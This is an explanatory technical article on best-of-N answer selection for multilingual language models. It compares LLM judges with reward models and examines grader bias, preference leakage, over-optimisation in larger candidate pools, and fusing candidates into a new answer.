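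It's reasonable to expect roughly similar gains in languages such as Italian, Korean or Polish, because strong generalist judges are almost as accurate on pairs in these languages as in French or German, and the generating models handle them well. The case for using a judge instead of an English-trained reward model may be even stronger in these languages, because the reward models performed so unevenly in 2024.

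For Yorùbá or Amharic, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Judges distinguish good answers from bad ones less clearly, and sometimes invent reasons for their ratings. But the candidates probably differ more in quality, so there is more to gain from avoiding the worst. If the generating model writes the language badly, all five candidates may be poor. None of the benchmarks measures how these effects combine.

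A small test with native speakers could show whether selection improves answers for one language and one product. The speakers would compare each selected answer with the greedy one, without knowing which is which. About 400 prompts are enough to detect a gain of 10 points, while a test with 100 prompts would reliably detect only gains of about 20 points or more.

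## Can win rates graded by another LLM be trusted?

GPT-4o decided every open-ended win in the main comparison, with no human readers. Khairi and colleagues used the May 2024 version and acknowledge that any selector's results are limited by how well it agrees with the evaluation metric. A gain in win rate could mean that users would prefer the selected answers, or only that GPT-4o rates them higher.

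Random mistakes by the grader are the smaller worry. Suppose the grader agrees with users in a share p of comparisons, and its mistakes have nothing to do with what the answers are like. If there are no ties, and gain means wins minus losses, then

measured gain = (2p − 1) × true gain

When p is 70%, a true gain of 30 points is measured as 12 on average, and a true gain of zero is still measured as zero. Random mistakes can therefore make a real difference between two selectors harder to detect, but they can't produce an average difference where none exists.

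Mistakes that the selector and grader share can produce a high win rate. Suppose both models give the first of the five birthday speeches an extra point because it is the longest. The selector picks it, and the grader also ranks it first. The selector is perfect by the grader's measure, but users get a speech with a true quality of 3.6, which is below the pool's average of 3.74.

### Which selector would GPT-4o favour?

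GPT-4o may favour answers chosen by Command A for two reasons. GPT-4o and Command A are both general-purpose chat models, so they may favour similar length, formatting and tone. Their tasks are also similar. With CHOPS, Command A compares the answers side by side, explains its assessment and picks the best, which is close to what a grader does with two answers. Khairi and colleagues note that pairwise judging fits well with pairwise win rates. The tasks are less alike with X-MBR, where Command A rates one candidate against a reference, but that prompt explicitly tells it to reward a matching style.

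The results by task fit this suspicion. The judge did best on open-ended prompts, which GPT-4o graded, while the reward model did best on mathematics and translation, which were graded with an answer key or an automatic measure. JETTS showed a similar split in English between AlpacaEval, which an LLM grades, and IFEval, which a program checks. However, reward models are trained heavily on mathematics, which could explain much of the pattern even if the judge and the grader share no preferences.

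The reward model, meanwhile, learned partly from the grader. GPT-4o rated how much better the preferred answer was in each of INF-ORM's training pairs, and Khairi and colleagues describe INF-ORM as engineered to score answers in line with GPT-4o. These ratings changed only how much each pair counted, not which answer was preferred. But an earlier version of the underlying Skywork data also included GPT-4 verdicts. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* gives these verdicts as the likely reason why a model trained on that version matched GPT-4's preferences much better than NVIDIA's own model did.

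GPT-4o could therefore favour either selector, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

Most research on biased graders concerns comparisons between generating models. In a comparison between selectors, by contrast, all the candidates come from one model. Any bias GPT-4o has for or against Aya's usual style applies to every answer in an Aya pool, so it can't help one selector much more than another. A grader's bias can affect the comparison only through differences between answers in the same pool.

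In the table, self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own answers. Preference leakage is a grader's tendency to favour a model that resembles it because the model learned from data produced by the grader or a related model.

| Bias | Effect when comparing generators | Effect when comparing selectors on the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | Helps the model with longer, more formatted answers | Helps the selector that picks such answers |
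| Self-preference | Helps the grader's own answers | None if the grader wrote no candidates |
| Leakage into the generating model | Helps models trained on the grader's text | Mostly cancels |
| Leakage into the selector | None | Helps selectors trained on the grader's preferences |
| Similar way of judging | None | Helps selectors that work like the grader |

GPT-4o wrote none of the candidates, so self-preference is not a serious problem in the main comparison. When the opponent was Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o may have been biased for or against Gemini's style, but this would have affected all the selectors about equally.

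### Length and formatting

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models can look past style. Each correct and each incorrect answer comes in three versions: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine combinations, which fall into three groups according to which answer has the more elaborate style. The table shows accuracy in each group, where guessing would give 50%:

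| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Incorrect answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 82.6% | 71.6% | 50.7% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |

The Skywork model chose the wrong answer more than half the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted. INF-ORM is much larger and may do better, but it was trained on preference data that Skywork's developers compiled, which gives some reason to suspect the same weakness.

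The grader can also be misled. *RewardBench* (2024) includes results for the same May 2024 version of GPT-4o that Khairi and colleagues used. The model chose the better answer in 91.0% of one set of ordinary pairs, but in only 50.7% of a set designed to mislead, where the worse answer responds to a similar but different request. Candidates in a normal pool rarely answer the wrong question, so this result is better evidence of the grader's general weakness than of its accuracy in the main comparison.

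These tests are in English. The closest multilingual evidence comes from the DIBJudge paper, which reports a correlation of 0.55 between length and rating in a conventionally fine-tuned judge. This correlation doesn't prove bias, because longer answers are sometimes better.

Samples from one model probably differ less in length than answers from different models, which limits the effect of length bias. But a selector with even a slight bias toward length will consistently choose longer candidates, and the grader's own length bias will then favour them on every prompt. Khairi and colleagues don't report how long the selected answers were. An easy first check would be to compare the average lengths of the selected and greedy answers.

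### How far preferences leak

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, the student, on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, with each teacher as judge. For each student, the leakage score is

(win rate from its own teacher − average from both teachers) / average from both teachers

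and the score for a pair is the mean of the two. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

The score averaged 23.6% over two English benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. It was still 19–22% when the training answers came from a model that had learned from the judge's answers. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was closely related to the teacher, as GPT-4 Turbo is to GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when the judge was more distantly related.

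GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage relative to each other (−0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students), so they gave nearly the same win rates. They may have similar preferences. INF-ORM is built on a Llama model, so this is another slight reason to think its judgments agree with GPT-4o's.

The score also fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students learned from the teachers' preferences between pairs of answers instead of from the teachers' text. INF-ORM's training is closer to this, because it learned from GPT-4o's assessments. But Li and colleagues measured how graders treat a student's own writing. A reward model only applies the preferences it has learned, so it might pass on more of them than a student's writing does.

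Much of the leakage came through surface features. In a later run with Gemini 2.0 as one of the judges, another model rewrote the answers to remove either style or formatting. For the GPT and Gemini students, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without style and to 9.8% without formatting. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on subjective tasks such as writing, so shared preferences could do most harm on prompts like a request for a birthday speech.

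The study measured self-preference only once, and the effect was small. The AlpacaEval leaderboard, which used a version of GPT-4 as grader, ranked that version one place higher than human voters did. It ranked three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT-family answers, an average of 1.33 places higher than the voters did.

### Do graders agree with people in each language?

Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu*, compared LLM judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena in 18 languages, using 200 pairs of answers per language. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

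α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The results were:

| Judge | Average alpha | Languages in which it agreed best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 6 |
| Command A | 0.26 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 | 5 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.20 | 1 |

GPT-4o therefore still disagreed with people 72% as much as would be expected by chance. No judge was best in every language. According to Khairi and colleagues, Command A did particularly well in Chinese, Vietnamese, French, Turkish and Dutch, two of which are in their selection experiments. Julia Kreutzer worked on both studies, and Command A is a Cohere model, so a replication by another group would be useful.

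These results give no reason to trust GPT-4o's verdicts more than Command A's. When the selector and grader disagree about which of two French answers is better, the selector may well be right.

Agreement is low partly because people often vote for a tie. Depending on the language, 27–43% of comparisons in the 2024 votes were ties. In the six most common languages, the average share of ties had risen from 29% to 40% in a year, perhaps because the models had become harder to tell apart. Five samples from one model are even more alike than answers from different models, so users might see no difference in many cases where GPT-4o picks a winner.

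In at least one test, reward models agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, on difficult prompts, a later version of GPT-4o matched human preferences 68.5% or 70.0% of the time, depending on its instructions. The reward model Athene-RM-70B matched them 66.9% of the time. By the formula at the start of this section, if a grader is about 70% accurate, the measured difference between selectors would be less than half the true difference, even without bias.

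There are still good reasons to think selection improves answers. On mathematics problems, the selected answers were more often correct, and in the 2024 tests of cross-lingual reward models, human graders clearly preferred the selected Spanish summaries. But neither result shows whether an LLM judge or a reward model is better at selecting open-ended writing, such as birthday speeches.

### Translated questions

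Another limitation is that a model translated the prompts from English. Translation can distort the wording, and it can't turn an English speaker's question into one a Japanese speaker would have asked.

Kreutzer and colleagues measured the first problem with 250 human-written prompts in each of five languages. They translated the prompts into another language and back, then had GPT-4o compare answers from Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B to both versions. On the original prompts, Aya led by 18 points on average. After translation, its lead was 20 to 32 points, depending on the translation system. In Chinese, Aya Expanse 8B went from 21 points behind to 20 points ahead when Aya Expanse 32B translated the prompts. Translating twice probably does more damage than the single translation in m-ArenaHard, but the result shows that translated prompts can favour one generating model over another.

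Much of this cancels out when comparing selectors, because they all choose from the same answers to the same prompt. A bigger problem is that a test made from English questions leaves out requests that depend on local customs and institutions, such as a condolence letter to a Japanese colleague or help with a French tax form. The CHOPS prompt includes an instruction to consider language and culture where relevant, which could help the judge on such requests. But the judge might do badly on them if, for example, its knowledge of Japanese customs is weak. A test without these requests can't show whether it would do well or badly on them.

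Kreutzer and colleagues recommend using prompts originally written in the target language, but such sets are small. Their survey lists one with 250 open-ended prompts in each of seven languages and another with 300 in each of three Southeast Asian languages.

### A test that separates quality from taste

A better comparison would give both selectors the same pools, generated from prompts that native speakers wrote. Shared pools matter because sampling settings alone can reverse a result. In Japanese, Kreutzer and colleagues found Qwen2.5 7B about 3 points ahead of Aya Expanse 8B at a temperature of 0.75 but 43 points behind at 1.0.

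Graders would then compare the two selected answers directly, instead of comparing each with the greedy answer. They could skip prompts where both selectors choose the same answer, since those can't separate the selectors. About 800 comparisons would be enough to detect a 10-point lead four times out of five, and fewer would be needed if many end in ties. That is about 130 comparisons for each of six languages, though this would only detect a lead averaged over the languages.

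Native speakers and GPT-4o would grade the same pairs of answers. The native speakers would not know which selector had chosen each answer, and could declare a tie. If CHOPS led by 8 points with GPT-4o and by 20 with people, GPT-4o would probably just be a noisy grader. If CHOPS had the same 8-point lead with GPT-4o but trailed with people, the lead would probably be due to CHOPS and GPT-4o favouring similar answers.

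Human grading is expensive, so LLM graders could cover a larger set of prompts. They should come from several developers, excluding OpenAI, Cohere and Meta, whose models shaped the two selectors. Combining verdicts from several graders is rare in practice, and only one of the 33 papers reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* did so. If the reward model did well when GPT-4o was the grader but fell behind with every unrelated grader, the most likely explanation would be its training on GPT-4o's ratings. Agreement among the graders would be weaker evidence, since they could all be biased towards long answers.

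Length therefore needs its own control. One way is to fit the verdicts to

P(A's choice beats B's) = σ(a + b · d)

where A and B are the selectors, d is how much longer A's choice is, and σ is the function that turns a number into a probability. The value of b shows how much the grader rewards length, and a shows which selector would win if the two answers were equally long. This can overcorrect, because a longer answer may contain something the user needed. Fitting the same formula to the native speakers' verdicts would show how much of the preference for length people share.

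## What happens with more candidates, or when none is good?

The main multilingual experiments used pools of five candidates. A larger pool usually contains a better best answer, so a perfect selector would only gain from more candidates. An imperfect selector can also do worse, because an answer can get the highest score by being very good or by being badly overrated, and every extra candidate makes both more likely. If overrated answers start to win, the chosen answers get worse as the pool grows, which researchers call over-optimisation.

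### When a larger pool makes the choice worse

Suppose a model writes three kinds of birthday speech. The flawed ones are eloquent but congratulate the wrong relative, and the selector overrates them:

| Speech | Share of samples | True quality | Selector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 8 | 8 |
| Ordinary | 65% | 5 | 5 |
| Flawed | 5% | 2 | 9 |

The selector picks a flawed speech whenever the pool contains one. The chance that none of the N speeches is flawed is 0.95^N, and the chance that all of them are ordinary is 0.65^N. The expected quality of the choice works out as

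2 + 6 × 0.95^N − 3 × 0.65^N

| Candidates | Perfect selector | This selector | Chance of choosing a flawed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5% |
| 4 | 7.28 | 6.35 | 19% |
| 10 | 7.92 | 5.55 | 40% |
| 20 | 8.00 | 4.15 | 64% |
| 40 | 8.00 | 2.77 | 87% |

This selector does best with four candidates, and by ten it does worse than a random pick. Yet it correctly ranks about 80% of pairs that differ in quality, so it would score reasonably well on a pairwise benchmark.

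Ordinary random noise doesn't have this effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, where both follow a bell curve. Measured from the average, an answer's expected quality is then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the winner's lead in score reflects higher quality, on average. With five candidates, the winner's score averages 1.64 standard deviations of quality above the mean, and its quality averages 0.82 above. With 40 candidates, the figures are 3.06 and 1.53. The winner from the larger pool is more overrated, but it is still a better answer on average. Extra candidates do harm only if the selector's largest errors favour bad answers, as they do with the flawed speeches.

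### How quickly real reward models get worse

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure over-optimisation without paying people to rate huge numbers of answers. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, used the small ones to select answers, and checked the selected answers with the large one. As the pool grew, the large model's score for the chosen answers first rose and then fell. The curve for best-of-n was

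R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here R is the gain over a single answer, n is the number of candidates, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. d measures how far selection shifts the output from what the model would normally write, and equals the square root of the KL divergence between the two. The researchers chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000.

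The decline is slow because d grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.90 for five to 1.65 for 40 and only 3.16 for 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that value, so if a reward model's choices were best at 40 candidates, they would still beat a single answer until the pool reached about 140,000. The speeches example is much harsher because its selector makes the same serious mistake every time.

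More training data and larger reward models both led to better choices. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the gain. They used a similar design, with a reward model of 70 billion parameters supplying up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory and experiments agree that the achievable gain grows roughly as

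√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is close to log n − 1. Beyond a certain pool size, the preference data no longer support any further gain. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from 80,000 pairs, about as many as INF-ORM learned from, to 800,000 would raise it by around 10%.

The theory also includes the share of the preference data that is relevant to a given prompt. If English preferences are a weaker guide to a good answer in Hindi than in English, the useful pool should be smaller in Hindi. The experiments didn't compare languages, so this is only a prediction.

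### What the theory guarantees

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit on how far BoN can fall short of a better way of answering the same prompt. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

R is now the highest possible reward, and ε² is the selector's average squared error on answers the model normally writes. C measures how well the model's samples cover the good answers. If the aim is always to give a good speech and 5% of the model's speeches are good, C is 1/0.05 = 20. The guarantee applies once N exceeds a constant times C · log(R/ε).

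The left-hand term shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The right-hand term grows because a small average error can include rare, large mistakes, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average squared error of 0.01 could mean that the selector overrates a quarter of all answers by 0.2, or one answer in a hundred by 1.0. In the first case, a pool of four has a 68% chance of including an overrated answer, and choosing it would lower quality by at most about 0.2. In the second, a pool of 100 has a 63% chance of including one, and choosing it could lower quality by the full 1.0. In both cases √(N · ε²) gives the size of the mistake.

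This is a worst case. Huang and colleagues show that for any sufficiently large N, some combination of model and selector loses roughly this much, but a particular reward model's errors may be much less damaging. BoN also comes close to the best possible guarantee if N is well chosen and no answer is vastly more common under the better way of answering than in the model's own samples. The theory assumes that each answer has a fixed score, so it covers reward models and separate ratings but not CHOPS, where the verdict on one answer can depend on the others in the prompt.

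In their experiments, choosing among even 8,192 candidates did little harm unless the reward model was weak. They used Phi-3-Mini to answer grade-school mathematics problems. Choosing answers with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sampled answer, while three reward models with 2 to 7 billion parameters raised it by 4.1% to 13.1%.

Huang and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule. It gives each candidate the weight

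max(0, (score − λ) / β)

and draws an answer with a probability roughly proportional to its weight. The developer sets β, and the program finds the λ that makes the weights average 1. Take the five speeches with scores of 6.2, 7.9, 4.1, 7.5 and 6.8. With β = 1, the second speech would win 41% of the time and the fourth 33%. If the selector mistakenly scored the third speech 8.5, that speech would win about two times in five instead of every time. The price is that the best speech also often loses when the scores are right. With the weak reward model, this rule turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%. With the better ones, it made little reliable difference.

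### More candidates in several languages

Khairi and colleagues tried larger pools with Aya Expanse 8B. When the same reward model chose and graded the answers, the score rose smoothly up to 40 candidates in English, French, Japanese and Russian. This confirms that larger pools contain answers the reward model rates more highly, but it can't show whether selection over-optimised for that model's scores, because the same scores were used for grading.

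Win rates over greedy decoding were much less regular. In some languages a larger pool reduced the gain, and occasionally the chosen answers lost to the greedy ones. Averaged over non-English languages, CHOPS was ahead of the reward model INF-ORM with about 5 to 15 candidates and behind it with more, up to the maximum of 20.

Khairi and colleagues think the reward model improved more reliably because it scores each answer in isolation, so its task is the same with five candidates or 20. With CHOPS, the judge has to compare all 20 in one long prompt. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The comparison used one generating model and development prompts. With 250 prompts in each of six languages, each gain has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points, so chance could have moved the crossover or even produced it.

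If long prompts are the problem, a developer could split 20 candidates into four groups of five, run CHOPS on each group, and then run it on the four winners. This takes five calls, and the judge never compares more than five answers at once. If CHOPS still fell behind, the cause would more likely be a mismatch between the preferences of Command A and GPT-4o.

The reward model showed no clear over-optimisation up to 20 candidates, as the slow decline measured by Gao and colleagues would suggest. Larger pools still brought diminishing returns. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi and colleagues found that gains from selection with their in-house reward model levelled off after about seven candidates, while Gupta and Srikumar saw gains level off at around 25.

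### Why did another judge keep improving up to 40?

The medical and scientific experiment by Zhang and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. Their judges rated answers separately, and the average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40, a factor of 2.2. If quality and scores follow bell curves and the selector is equally accurate throughout, the gain should grow in proportion to the best candidate's expected lead over the average one. That lead is 1.03 standard deviations with 4 candidates and 2.16 with 40, so the gain should slightly more than double. The gain grew about as much as expected, with no sign of over-optimisation.

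The list of criteria is probably the most important difference from the multilingual study. The judge's prompt contained the same list that the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, used to score the chosen answer one criterion at a time, so the judge had the grader's definition of a good answer. With CHOPS, Command A has to write its own checklist, which GPT-4o is not given.

This also limits what the result means for users, because both the selector and the grader would overrate an answer that satisfies the list but is worse in some other way. One of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, comes from the same model family as the grader. But selecting with the other judge, a Qwen model, also beat a single answer in every setting, so the shared family can't explain the whole gain.

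The tasks also left more room for improvement. The models generating the answers had 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the smaller one's single answers scored only 26.4 out of 100 on the medical questions and 36.5 on the scientific ones. Medical answers are also usually easier to compare than birthday speeches, because an answer that mentions four of the important facts is clearly better than one that mentions two.

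The contrast may also come partly from how the studies measure improvement. A rubric score keeps rising as an answer improves, but a win over the greedy answer counts once, however large the margin. Once most selected answers beat the greedy one, finding better ones hardly changes the win rate. This could explain why win rates level off, but not why CHOPS falls behind a reward model measured in the same way. The studies also use different baselines (a sampled answer in one and a greedy answer in the other), but a fixed baseline can't explain why a gain grows with N.

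The rating format fits Khairi and colleagues' explanation, because each judge call contained one answer however large the pool. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test a reward model or a judge that reads all the candidates together, so their results can't confirm that explanation. They do show that a general-purpose model rating answers one at a time can work well in large pools if it has detailed criteria for each prompt.

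### When no candidate is good

A selector can't return anything better than the best answer in the pool. If 30% of a model's answers to a prompt are acceptable, five samples will all be unacceptable about 17% of the time. If only 5% are acceptable, this happens 77% of the time with five samples and 13% with 40. In a language the model writes badly, almost none of its answers to some prompts may be acceptable, and then more samples barely help.

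BoN returns an answer even when no candidate is good. Under the CHOPS prompt, the judge has to give the number of the best candidate and has no option to reject them all. A reward model's top score doesn't show whether any candidate is good either, because its scores aren't comparable across prompts.

Another option is to write a better answer. Zhang and colleagues had a judge give feedback on one answer, which the generating model then revised once. This raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. In *Making, not Taking*, Khairi and colleagues propose Fusion-of-N, in which a judge, called the fusor, receives the request and all the candidates in random order. It writes a short comparison of their strengths and weaknesses, then a new answer that combines the best parts. For the grandmother's birthday, it could take the opening of one speech and a family story from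 another, and leave out the English passage in a third.

The researchers compared fusion with selection by their in-house reward model. Both methods used the same five samples, and Command A did the fusing. GPT-4o judged the results against answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11 languages. When Aya Expanse 8B wrote the samples, fusion had a higher win rate in every language, by 8.0 points on average. When Command A wrote them, fusion was ahead in nine languages, and the average lead was 3.8 points.

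The 3.8-point lead is the better measure of fusion itself. A 111-billion-parameter model that rewrites an 8-billion-parameter model's answers can add its own knowledge and style, but Command A has no such advantage over its own samples. The standard error of this average is about 1 point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Judge bias is harder to rule out, because an answer that combines points from five others could easily be longer, and GPT-4o may favour longer answers. The result also depended on the opponent. In Chinese, fusion with Command A scored 3.5 points lower than selection when each was compared with Gemini, yet GPT-4o preferred the fused answers to the selected ones by 55.2% to 38.4% when it compared them directly.

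### Translation, mathematics and the wrong language

Translation provides the clearest evidence that fusion can outperform perfect selection. Khairi and colleagues used XComet-XL with human reference translations to identify the best of Command A's five samples for each text. The fused translations scored higher on average than these best samples in German, Russian and Chinese, with a lead of 0.8 points in Chinese. In the other seven languages, a perfect selector would have done better than fusion.

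The size of fusion's lead over the reward model is less certain. The paper's introduction gives 3.7 points, but its chart shows leads of 3.0 to 16.3 points, which average 7.5. If the chart is right, the translations the reward model chose in Chinese were 15.5 points worse than the best available. Part of fusion's lead would then be due to the reward model selecting very poorly on this task.

Fusion helped little on the MGSM mathematics problems. It scored 0.4 points higher than selection in German, a difference of one problem in 250, and 0.4 to 2.8 points lower in the other six languages. It never beat a perfect selector. Fusion can use parts of two different speeches, but if two solutions to a mathematics problem end in different numbers, at least one is wrong and combining them doesn't help.

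Fusion also needs a large model, because small models are more useful for rating answers than for writing them. Replacing the 27-billion-parameter Gemma with Command A raised the win rate of fused answers by 5.5 points, although the models differ in more than size. Fusion was most useful with few candidates. It needed only two samples to gain about 6 points against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while selection needed about four. In German and Chinese, the two methods performed about equally with larger pools.

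A fused answer can contain new mistakes, including being in the wrong language, whereas a selected answer is at least something the generating model wrote in response to the prompt. On geography questions in English, Hindi, Japanese, Swahili and Thai, 98.86% of fused answers were in the right language, compared with 99.05% of selected ones, a difference of only about two answers in a thousand. Khairi and colleagues suspect that their English-only instructions caused this gap. However, the fused answers were more often factually correct (58.6% against 49.8%).

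Those pools had one answer from each of five large models, including Command A, whose own answers were correct only 40.5% of the time. As the fusor, Command A made good use of answers from models that knew more, even though it doesn't officially support Swahili or Thai. Five samples from one weak model would help it much less, because they are likely to share the same gaps. Khairi and colleagues suggest that selection with a reward model may be safer in languages with little training data, where general-purpose models still write poorly.
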